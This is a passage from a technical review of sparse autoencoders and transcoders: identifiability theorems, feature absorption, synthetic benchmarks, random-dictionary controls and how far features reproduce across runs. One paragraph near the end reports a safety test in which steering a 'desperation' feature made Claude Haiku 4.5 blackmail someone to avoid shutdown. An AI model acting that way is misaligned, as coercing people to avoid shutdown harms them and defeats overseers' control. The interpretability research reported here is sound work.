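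For $M = 16{,}000$ and $K = 50$, removing a single direction would push the number of terms on some input to at least 100. A second theorem, which holds for almost every arrangement of the true directions, gives the bound

$$k \ge 1 + (d - 1)\,\frac{M - m}{M}$$

for any rival with more than $d$ directions. In 4,000 dimensions, removing 1,000 of the 16,000 directions would require at least 251 terms.

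These conclusions are strong, but the richness condition is very hard to satisfy. It requires every possible set of 50 features to occur together, including sets that would never appear together in sensible text. No finite collection of texts can satisfy it, because finitely many points always fit on finitely many lines.

The theorem also leaves room for a rival of the same size that uses slightly more terms. Replace $a_2$ with a direction along $a_2 - a_1$. An input that contains feature 2 without feature 1 now needs one extra term, because

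$$z_2 a_2 = z_2 (a_2 - a_1) + z_2 a_1,$$

while every other input needs no more terms than before. This dictionary is exact with at most $K + 1$ terms. Only the limit on the number of terms excludes it, and researchers who train an SAE don't know what $K$ is.

### Dictionaries that are too small

Researchers also do not know $M$, which may be far larger than any dictionary they can train. The directions in an undersized dictionary could in principle represent blends of true features. Peng and colleagues compare this to a person with a small vocabulary who often sees a tree beside a pavement. Using one word for the pair saves space, but to describe a tree standing alone, the person then needs a second word meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" also make only two words, and they give shorter descriptions.

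Their recovery principle makes this precise. It assumes that exactly $K$ true features are active on every input, and that their strengths spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. Whenever one feature is active, each other feature must be absent with at least some fixed probability. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these fractions for all features outside the $m$ most common. Consider a well-separated dictionary of $m$ directions, with at most $K$ active, whose squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. It recovers every true feature with

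$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

Here, recovery means that some learned direction is nearly parallel to $a_i$ and that the learned feature is active on nearly the same inputs. The constant $C$ depends on how close the match must be, but not on $m$ or $M$.

The proof first shows that if a dictionary reconstructs one true active set accurately, a single learned active set must span almost the same space. This step requires separation, which keeps the best code from changing much between neighbouring activations. The proof then isolates the individual features by comparing overlapping active sets, much as in Theorem 1.

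The guarantee is a weak guide to what a real dictionary contains. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i^2$, the number of features the guarantee covers grows only as the square root of $m$. For 16,384 directions, that number is 128 times an unknown constant. The value of $C$ in the proof also exceeds $10^{7000}$ for $K = 50$, so the condition holds only if the features outside the top $m$ almost never occur. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the features in simulations, and they tested the principle's predictions on two text-embedding models. The theorem is best read as an explanation of why small dictionaries might favour common true features over blends.

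### Allowing for error and an unknown number of features

Nelson and colleagues ask when two SAEs trained on the same data must end up with nearly the same directions and strengths, up to order and sign. They don't assume that true features exist. Their separation condition applies only to the combined features of any two active sets that occur, so researchers can estimate it from data. Each feature must also appear in two active sets that share no other feature. When these and some milder conditions hold, the difference between the two SAEs shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

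The theorem requires the error to be very small on every input. With 40 active features, it must stay below about 0.7% of the length of the longest activation, even if the feature directions are perpendicular. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 40 active features on the small model Pythia-160M, after scaling every activation to length 1. An ordinary TopK SAE had a mean squared error of 0.166, so the typical error was about 40% of the activation's length. The limit is probably too strict, because on artificial data their best design gave nearly identical results in different runs even though its error was about 3%. Still, the theorem doesn't cover any SAE that they trained on a real network.

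While formalising the proof in Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about variety was too weak. The proof needs sufficiently varied feature strengths among inputs that share an active set in both SAEs, but the assumption only required this among inputs that share one in the first SAE. The corrected assumption requires the strengths for each active set of $k$ features to fill some region with positive volume in $k$ dimensions. This fails if several features together describe something with fewer degrees of freedom, such as a curve. Nelson and colleagues consider such cases pathological, which may be optimistic if some properties of language lie along curves.

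*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves a uniqueness theorem that doesn't require knowing the number of true features, $n$. The theorem assumes exact reconstruction, nearly perpendicular feature directions and a small, fixed maximum number of features per input. It also assumes that, of the inputs that contain feature $i$, the fraction that also contain another feature $j$ is far below $1/\sqrt{n}$.

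Any other decomposition that meets the same conditions either has nearly the same directions or splits some of them into groups of directions. A positive combination of the directions in each group approximately equals the original direction. The smallest set of features is therefore unique.

For 16,000 true features, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 0.8%. Overlap in language often exceeds this limit, since a text that mentions Wimbledon has far more than a 0.8% chance of mentioning tennis. The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues allows much more overlap. Under it, tennis could appear in 99% of texts about Wimbledon, as long as it was absent from the other 1%. But the limit in Chen and colleagues' theorem seems to matter for their training method. In artificial data with 256 true features, the share of features the method recovered fell sharply as the overlap approached 1/16, which is $1/\sqrt{256}$.

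### When one feature implies another

Some properties always come with another. Every text about a dog is also about an animal. Let $i$ be a parent feature that is active whenever its child $j$ is. For any number $c$,

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + c\,z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - c\,a_i).$$

The two sides are equal because the terms containing $c$ cancel. The same substitution produced the rival with $K + 1$ terms, where the extra term appeared only on inputs that contained feature 2 without feature 1. Here the substitution adds no terms, because a child never occurs without its parent. Each value of $c$ gives another exact dictionary, provided that the parent's new strength, $z_i + c\,z_j$, is never negative.

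If $c$ is positive, both features are active on the same inputs as before. The data can therefore show when the child is active, but not its exact direction, because any amount of the parent's direction could be subtracted from it.

Negative values can do more damage. Let both strengths be 1 and set $c = -1$:

$$a_i + a_j = (1 - 1)\,a_i + 1\,(a_j + a_i).$$

In feature absorption, the parent feature stops activating, and one term along the combined direction replaces two. This improves both kinds of sparsity measure. The number of active features falls from 2 to 1, and if the original directions are perpendicular, the L1 norm falls from 2 to about 1.41 once the combined direction is scaled to length 1.

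Tang and colleagues describe a dictionary with one feature for Border Collies and another that responds to the other breeds of dog. Someone who labelled the second feature "dog" would wrongly conclude that the model had not detected a dog in a text about a Border Collie. They prove that if an encoder can give each family of related concepts one feature, it can also move a single concept in any family to a feature of its own. The proof shows that absorption is possible, but not how often it happens.

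Absorption is exact only if the two strengths keep a fixed ratio. If the parent's strength is 1.1 and the child's is 1, then $c = -1$ leaves the parent a strength of 0.1. An SAE with too few terms can drop this remainder and add a squared error of only 0.01. If the parent's strength is 1 and the child's is 2, the same substitution would give the parent a strength of −1, which SAEs don't normally allow.

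Peng and colleagues use this variation to extend the recovery principle to families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If the strengths vary freely, a near-optimal dictionary with the right number of terms has features that fire in nearly the same places as the parent and each child, at least for families that are common enough.

One explanation for absorption is that the dictionary has too few features, or that too few can be active at once. Suppose the true features are "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one learned feature, the best choice is a blend that fires for every pet. With two, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no feature fires for pets in general. With three, the dictionary can represent all three separately. On this account, the parent feature disappears in medium-sized dictionaries and returns in large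 ones, provided that enough features can be active. Peng and colleagues report some cases of this for features that detect a word's first letters. But if a parent and child keep a nearly fixed ratio, a larger dictionary is unlikely to separate them.

### Features that never come apart

Two true features are even harder to separate when they always occur together. If their strengths keep a fixed ratio, so that $z_j = r z_i$, their combined contribution is always $z_i(a_i + r a_j)$. We can then recover the combined direction and its strength, but not the two individual features.

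If the strengths vary separately, we can recover the plane that the two directions span and the inputs on which the pair is active, but the directions themselves may remain ambiguous. For example, suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and neither strength is ever more than twice the other. The directions $(2, 1)/\sqrt5$ and $(1, 2)/\sqrt5$ then also reproduce every activation with non-negative strengths and no more than two terms. For the activation (1, 1), the L1 norm is 2 with the true directions and about 1.49 with the alternative pair, so an L1 penalty would favour the wrong pair.

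More varied text can help if it includes inputs on which only one of the two features is active. If the model never represents one without the other, it isn't clear in what sense they are two features.

### Whether the loss is lowest at the true features

The recovery principle shows that, for common features, a dictionary can both have a low error and contain the true directions. But it assumes the best possible sparse codes, which O'Neill and colleagues proved a simple encoder can't always find. The usual training loss also doesn't require the directions to be well separated.

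Tang and colleagues show that when at most one true feature is active at a time, an SAE has zero loss as long as it reconstructs each true direction correctly, using any combination of learned features. Suppose the four true directions point right, left, up and down in a plane. An SAE with a ReLU can learn the four diagonals instead. An input pointing right activates the two diagonals on that side, each with strength 0.71, and their sum is the original vector. The error is zero for all four inputs, even though none of the learned directions is a true one. Limiting the SAE to one active learned feature per input would exclude this solution, but a limit of two would still allow it.

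The condition also covers transcoders, which must turn each true feature's input direction into its output direction. Transcoders have an extra source of ambiguity, because their encoder directions could remain partly undetermined even if a theorem showed that the MLP's outputs determine their decoder directions and strengths. An encoder direction has to give the right strength on inputs where its feature is active, which barely constrains its components along directions in which those inputs don't vary. The fixed weight between two features, $v_i \cdot e_j$, could therefore differ between transcoders that make identical predictions on the data.

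*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses SAEs that have no biases and use the same directions in the encoder and decoder. In one example, the true directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, which combine to give the activation (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly the true directions gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it ranks the second feature below the first, although the second is the strongest, and misses the third.

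The last two directions cancel, so strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same activation as 0.2 and 0. No method could recover the strengths from this activation. Cui and colleagues present the failure as a limitation of SAEs, but it occurs because the example violates the separation assumption, not because of the loss function.

Their positive result concerns the limit in which true features become so rare that two almost never occur together. In that limit, the true directions minimise the loss if no two of them form an angle of less than 90 degrees. The minimum is unique if the SAE has exactly as many features as there are true ones. Neither the extreme rarity nor the matching number of features is realistic for a language model, where researchers typically allow dozens of active features per token and don't know the true number.

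### Whether training gets there

Training can also get stuck at a solution that is clearly worse than the best one, as in the earlier example where one feature fires for two inputs and another stays dead. Tang and colleagues prove that such solutions are common when true features rarely occur together. For any grouping of the true features that puts at least two in the same group, if an encoder can assign one learned feature to each group, there is a "spurious partial minimum" with exactly that grouping and a loss above zero. Changing only the decoder can't reduce the loss there, and neither can changing only the encoder unless the grouping changes.

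The number of these points grows very quickly with the number of features. There are 115,975 ways to sort ten features into groups, and all but one put at least two features together. If the ten directions are perpendicular, an encoder can produce every one of these groupings. But training may not usually end at one of them, because changing the encoder and decoder together may still reduce the loss.

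Tang and colleagues also trained an SAE with 131,072 features on Llama 3.1 8B. Restarting its dead features during training lowered the final loss, as we would expect if some of them had been stuck, but this doesn't show that the restarted features match true features.

Chen and colleagues prove that one training method recovers the true features under strong conditions. The true directions must be random, each input may contain only a few of them, and all of them must occur about equally often. Chen and colleagues give each learned feature a fixed negative bias, which controls how often it fires, and scale down the SAE's output until the learned features do not influence one another during training. After a fixed number of steps, every true direction has at least one learned direction almost parallel to it.

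The method works by starting with so many random directions that some already lie close to each true feature. With 384 true features, three of them active at equal strength on each input, and learned features that fire on 1% of inputs, the theorem requires about $384 \times 100^3$ learned features, or 384 million. Chen and colleagues needed at most three times as many learned features as true ones in their experiments, where the learned features did influence one another. Once one learned feature matched a true feature, the reconstruction error no longer contained it, so the others were less likely to learn it again. The proof doesn't cover this more practical version. It also doesn't address the learned features that match no true direction, and a researcher who doesn't already know the true features couldn't tell which ones those are.

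## Tests with known features, random dictionaries and simple baselines

The uniqueness theorems assume conditions that nobody can check in a trained language model. In practice, researchers judge dictionaries mostly by reconstruction error and by how easy their features are to interpret, but neither measure shows that the directions are correct.

Low error is weak evidence because some combination of directions from a large dictionary will reproduce a good part of almost any activation, even if the directions are arbitrary. With 73,728 directions and 160 active at a time, there are about $10^{494}$ possible combinations. Readability is also weak evidence, since text is full of patterns that people recognise. A feature that fires on the word "however" is easy to describe whether or not the model uses it.

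Better tests use data whose true features the researchers chose, compare trained dictionaries with random ones, or check whether features work better than simpler tools on a given task.

### Artificial data with known features

In *SynthSAEBench*, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso represent 16,384 features as random directions in 768 dimensions. Their program generates each activation by picking which features are present, drawing a strength for each and adding up the directions scaled by those strengths, so the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly. An activation contains 34 features on average. They also gave the data some awkward properties of language. The most common features appear in up to 40% of activations and the rarest in one in 2,000. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a child appears only with its parent and never with a sibling.

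The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because real dictionaries are presumably smaller than the set of true features too. Two scores measure what they recover:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each learned direction with a different true one, choosing the pairs that match best overall, and averages the cosine similarities. A perfect dictionary scores 1 and a random one would score below 0.15.
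- The F1 score treats each learned feature as a detector for the true feature it most resembles. It is high only if the detector rarely fires without the true feature and rarely misses it.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these data and reported MCCs between 0.56 and 0.79. The best F1 in *SynthSAEBench* is about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, which are linear classifiers trained on labelled examples, reach 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. Training SAEs is a harder task because it uses no labels, but the probe results show that the information was linearly readable from the activations.

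Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed activations poorly. They have to reconstruct each activation from their first 128 features alone, then from their first 512, and so on. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick one feature at a time and subtract it before picking the next, had the lowest error but low MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso crowded the true directions into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit reconstructed the activations even better but recovered the features even less well, apparently because it was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. The more powerful encoders that O'Neill and colleagues recommend may have the same problem.

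Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the trees and correlations and gave each SAE the same number of features as the data, 3,200, and the correct average number of active features, 20. But they used only 100 dimensions, so the directions were very crowded. When all the true features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only three with a cosine above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, perhaps because its strict limit on active features left less room for alternatives.

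The results changed when some features were much more common than others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This fits the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues, which guarantees recovery only for common features.

Which design is best remains unclear. Korznikov and colleagues also trained their SAEs on the *SynthSAEBench* data, where TopK did best and Matryoshka, which had done best for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, did worst. The two groups used different training settings, which may matter as much as the design. In Korznikov and colleagues' run, designs with lower reconstruction error mostly recovered more of the known features, so the error is informative but not reliable enough to show that a dictionary is right.

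### A language model with a known basis

Artificial data may lack some property of language that matters. For *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained a small language model on simple children's stories. The model has five layers, a 256-dimensional residual stream and MLPs that use a sparse basis by design. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations at each token, so its output is exactly a sum of eight known directions, each multiplied by a neuron's activation.

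The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. They scored 86.6% on an automated interpretability test where guessing scores 50%, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary transformer with the same loss. On 15 of 16 prompts, the predicted word kept at least 95% of its probability when the researchers switched off all but a set of at most 50 neurons. The median set size was 12 neurons.

The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer's MLP, each with 8,192 features. To measure recovery, they found the decoder direction most similar to each neuron's true output direction and averaged the cosine similarities. A random dictionary of this size would score about 0.23. The errors in the table are normalised squared errors, and all figures are averages over three training runs.

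| Method and active features | SAE recovery | Transcoder recovery | SAE error | Transcoder error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 | 0.378 | 0.661 | 6.8% | 2.4% |
| TopK, 8 | 0.464 | 0.709 | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| TopK, 16 | 0.469 | 0.720 | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| BatchTopK, 8 | 0.411 | 0.701 | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Matryoshka, 8 | 0.365 | 0.559 | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The transcoder's recovery score is at least 50% higher than the SAE's in every row. This is surprising because the vector the SAE reconstructs is a sparse sum, as its design assumes.

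The researchers think the transcoder did better because an SAE can reach a low error with directions that are geometrically convenient but play no part in the MLP's computation. A transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's response to its whole range of inputs, which rules out many of those directions. The researchers also considered whether the transcoder did better only because it has the same form as this MLP. It could copy the MLP exactly with TopK and eight active features, but it still did better in the other four rows, where it couldn't. The amortisation gap may also play a part, since the SAE's simple encoder has to infer the active neurons from the sum of their outputs.

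An ordinary MLP has no such sparse form, so the transcoder's advantage might be smaller there. Even in this test, the average cosine was only 0.71 although the error was below 1%. The encoder directions matched less well, at 0.56, and the fixed weights between transcoder features depend on those directions. Two features could therefore appear more or less strongly connected than the neurons they represent.

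The same model also gives some evidence about superposition. The researchers trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each sparse neuron's activity corresponded mainly to about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones, often with unrelated meanings. So compressing a sparse computation can produce polysemantic neurons. Imitating the dense layer would be a harder and more realistic test for a transcoder.

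### Dictionaries with random parts

For an ordinary language model, nobody has a list of true features to compare with. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared trained SAEs with SAEs that had limited opportunity to learn. They used the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and restricted the SAEs in three ways:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns normally.
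- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but it must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder directions are random and never change, but the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, 160 of them active. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the one or five features most relevant to a concept, such as a person's profession. Guessing would score 0.5. The causal editing score measures whether swapping feature strengths can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

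| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88. About 30% of the features with frozen encoders scored above 0.7.

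Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted dictionaries match trained ones, but their headline figures use the best restricted dictionary for each measure, and no single one does well on all of them. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Training clearly helps, but less than one would hope if trained dictionaries found real features and restricted ones found only noise.

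The restricted dictionaries are also only partly random. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Korznikov and colleagues partly address this by raising the minimum cosine with the random start to 0.95, which lowers the possible cosine with a true feature to 0.31. Probing with one feature then scored 0.64 and causal editing 0.68, so most of the performance remained. When the decoder is frozen instead, the encoder still learns when each feature should fire, which is what the interpretability and probing tests measure.

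The frozen encoder is a cleaner control for those two tests. It did worse than the trained SAE but much better than guessing, probably because almost any concept will match some of its 73,728 random detectors by chance.

The causal editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, the score barely separated a fully trained SAE from a useless one. The trained SAE scored 0.527, while one frozen-decoder SAE scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and its probes performed at chance.

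Researchers can randomise the language model instead of the SAE. Thomas Heap and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that these scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer models.

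Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, and interpretability fell almost to chance. High scores seem to require only that a token enters the network as the same vector each time, and a random network preserves enough of that pattern for an SAE to find features that are easy to describe.

The features of the trained and random models differed in a way that the interpretability score did not reflect. In the trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they stood for more abstract properties. In the random models, most features in every layer responded to only one or a few tokens.

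These controls cast more doubt on the measures than on the features. If a partly random dictionary nearly passes a test, a trained dictionary's pass is weak evidence for it, but not evidence against it. Korznikov and colleagues also describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than of SAEs in general. The experiments with known answers cast more doubt on the features themselves, because they compare the learned directions with the correct ones.

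Chanin checked several measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, against the artificial data. Probing with a few features tracked MCC reasonably well, but with 16 features per probe, nearly every SAE scored above 99% on single-feature tasks, whether its MCC was 0.56 or 0.79. A dictionary made of the true directions scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. At some settings, scores on this measure and a related one, targeted probe perturbation, also got worse as SAEs trained for longer on a real model. Chanin advises against using either measure.

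### Detecting and steering known concepts

An imperfect dictionary might still be useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features help detect concepts in the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these SAE probes with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

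In the main comparison, the method that does best on validation data is chosen for each task, as a practitioner might do. With plenty of balanced training data, adding SAE probes to the available methods changed the choice on 14 of the 113 tasks and made the average result slightly worse. Adding them also gave no average gain with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more when data were poor, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to overfit. SAE probes did no better than plain logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test text differed from the training text.

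One of those tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room" in test sentences written in a different language from the training sentences. The SAE probe used a feature for mentions of living rooms, but also one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the result a little. A probe can evidently rely on accidental patterns even when its features have clear descriptions.

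The gap between SAE features and supervised probes also appears in *SynthSAEBench*, where every true feature is a direction. Poor probing results with SAE features are therefore not good evidence that language models lack such directions, since a dictionary that recovers them imperfectly would give the same result.

Steering means changing a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. With an SAE, researchers usually fix one feature at a high strength for every token. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, uses a language model to give each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. SAEs scored lower than simple baselines, including steering along the difference between the average activations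 with and without the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

A later result changes part of this ranking. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the benchmark had relied on poorly chosen features. They looked for features that fired often in Stack Exchange posts with a given user-assigned tag, such as "baseball", and rarely in other posts. They then removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and kept up to 50 of the best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas *AxBench* had used one setting for all. With these changes, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, although prompting still did better.

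This suggests that bad labels and settings caused much of the original result. But Jørgensen and Hansen tested only concepts for which they had found a good feature, so the SAE may have no suitable feature for other concepts. Their method also needs labelled data, and not needing it was one of the main attractions of SAEs.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

A common defence of SAEs is that comparisons with probes and prompts measure the wrong thing, because SAEs are meant to find unknown concepts rather than detect known ones. Training a probe requires examples of a concept that someone already has in mind, while an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without such examples. It could therefore reveal a concept that nobody had thought to test.

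I think the distinction is fair, but it makes the tests with known answers and with random dictionaries more important. A researcher looking for unknown concepts starts without labelled examples and must rely on feature descriptions, which can look convincing even when the dictionary is partly random. An unexpected concept may also be rare, and SAEs missed the rare features in the artificial data.

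Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to look for wrong labels and accidental patterns in datasets, a task close to discovery. They found such problems, but simple methods without SAEs revealed similar ones. They also mention earlier successes, such as using SAE feature graphs to remove bias from a classifier, though each of those studies examined a single example in detail. SAEs may be most useful for suggesting candidates, which researchers can then check with labelled data or interventions.

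Choosing what to intervene on is difficult because similar-looking features can have different effects. Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* includes a preliminary study of this problem by Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner. Two cross-layer transcoder features fired on "green", had similar top examples and promoted similar words. When the researchers asked a model what colour grass is, suppressing one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

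The features' connections to later features explained the difference. The one that affected the original answer connected to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other connected to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. Suppressing this second feature made the model give the code for blue when the researchers asked for the code for green.

The researchers ranked these connections by combining the fixed weights between features with statistics on which features are active together, so pairs that rarely interact on real text count for less.

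They then assembled ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that feature. In the scores below, 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would give 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
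|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All of these | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, partly because the researchers had chosen features that looked alike. Downstream features helped, but the model still often ranked the wrong feature first. Ten groups are too few to estimate how large the benefit would be in general.

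The researchers also applied the method to a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. The model normally identifies the scenario as a test and refuses. Several features seemed to concern desperation, but only one had strong connections to features about acting on it rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model blackmail someone, but strengthening the others did not.

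## How far independently trained dictionaries agree

If a dictionary's features belong to the model, a second dictionary trained on the same model should contain the same features. Researchers can test this on a real language model even though nobody has a list of its true features. They change the dictionary's size, its training text or its random seed, which sets the starting weights, and count how many features recur. A feature that doesn't recur probably depends partly on the particular training run. But a recurring feature may still be wrong, because two runs that minimise the same loss can learn the same blend of true features.

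### Matching features between dictionaries

Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one dictionary may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Researchers usually compare decoder directions and count two features as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Such a match is very unlikely by chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with it.

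Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. If that is the threshold for a match, a blend of two features can match both of them. For example, the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with each. One-to-one matching, which the mean correlation coefficient also uses, prevents the blend from being matched to both. However, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that one-to-one matching and taking the nearest direction gave almost identical sets of matched features.

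Another way to compare features is to correlate their activations across many texts. This works even for dictionaries from different models, whose directions lie in different spaces. Peng and colleagues used it on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features in each model's largest dictionary had a match in the other's with a correlation of at least 0.7.

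Similarity in direction and similarity in activation largely agree. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, matched features by direction in a small model, Pythia-70M, and then compared their activations. The median correlation was 0.90 between matched features and at most 0.03 between a feature and its second-best match, so the matches were much better than the loose matching threshold would guarantee.

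An average similarity score doesn't show how many features match closely. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched features in TopK SAEs trained on a language model, and conclude that high consistency is achievable. But the average would also be 0.80 if half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, and then only half the features would pass the usual threshold.

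### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on an MLP in Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. A feature counted as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

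When Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries on Pythia activations with nine different seeds, about 35% of the features in a given run appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Many of the unmatched features look interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. Its assigned partner in the other run fired on fragments of longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. A single dictionary therefore misses interpretable features that another run would have found, and a good explanation does not show that a feature will reappear in another run.

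These figures may overstate the agreement. The seed experiments by Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same training data order in every run, which Lim and colleagues say probably makes the runs easier to match.

### Stable and unstable features

Comparing two runs shows how many features they share, but not whether an unmatched feature rarely recurs or the other run just happened to miss it. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. A feature's stability score is the fraction of the other 95 runs that contain a match for it. They call a feature stable if its score is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

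The average score was about 0.75. Roughly half the features were stable and a tenth were unstable. More training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
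| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The old ReLU design is by far the most reproducible, but it reconstructs activations worst. JumpReLU looks like a better compromise than TopK, since when both explain 90.2% of the variance, JumpReLU has more stable features and a third as many unstable ones. The more stable design isn't necessarily the more correct one, though. In an artificial test by Song and colleagues with 16 true features, TopK recovered the true directions much better than the ReLU design, with an average cosine of 0.97 compared to 0.63.

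In GPT-2, the unstable features matter less to the model's output than the stable ones. They also fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44%, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them from the reconstruction. Removing the unstable features still did much less harm to both the variance explained and GPT-2's next-token predictions.

The explanations of stable and unstable features also differ. The word "substring" appears in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature fires on words that begin with "Tro", while a typical stable one fires on "no longer" and similar negations. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 sorted features into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

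The best evidence that stability reflects something the model learned comes from a control with a randomly initialised GPT-2. SAEs trained on the random model had few stable features, though explanations of their features could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had found with Pythia.

### Different directions in the same subspace

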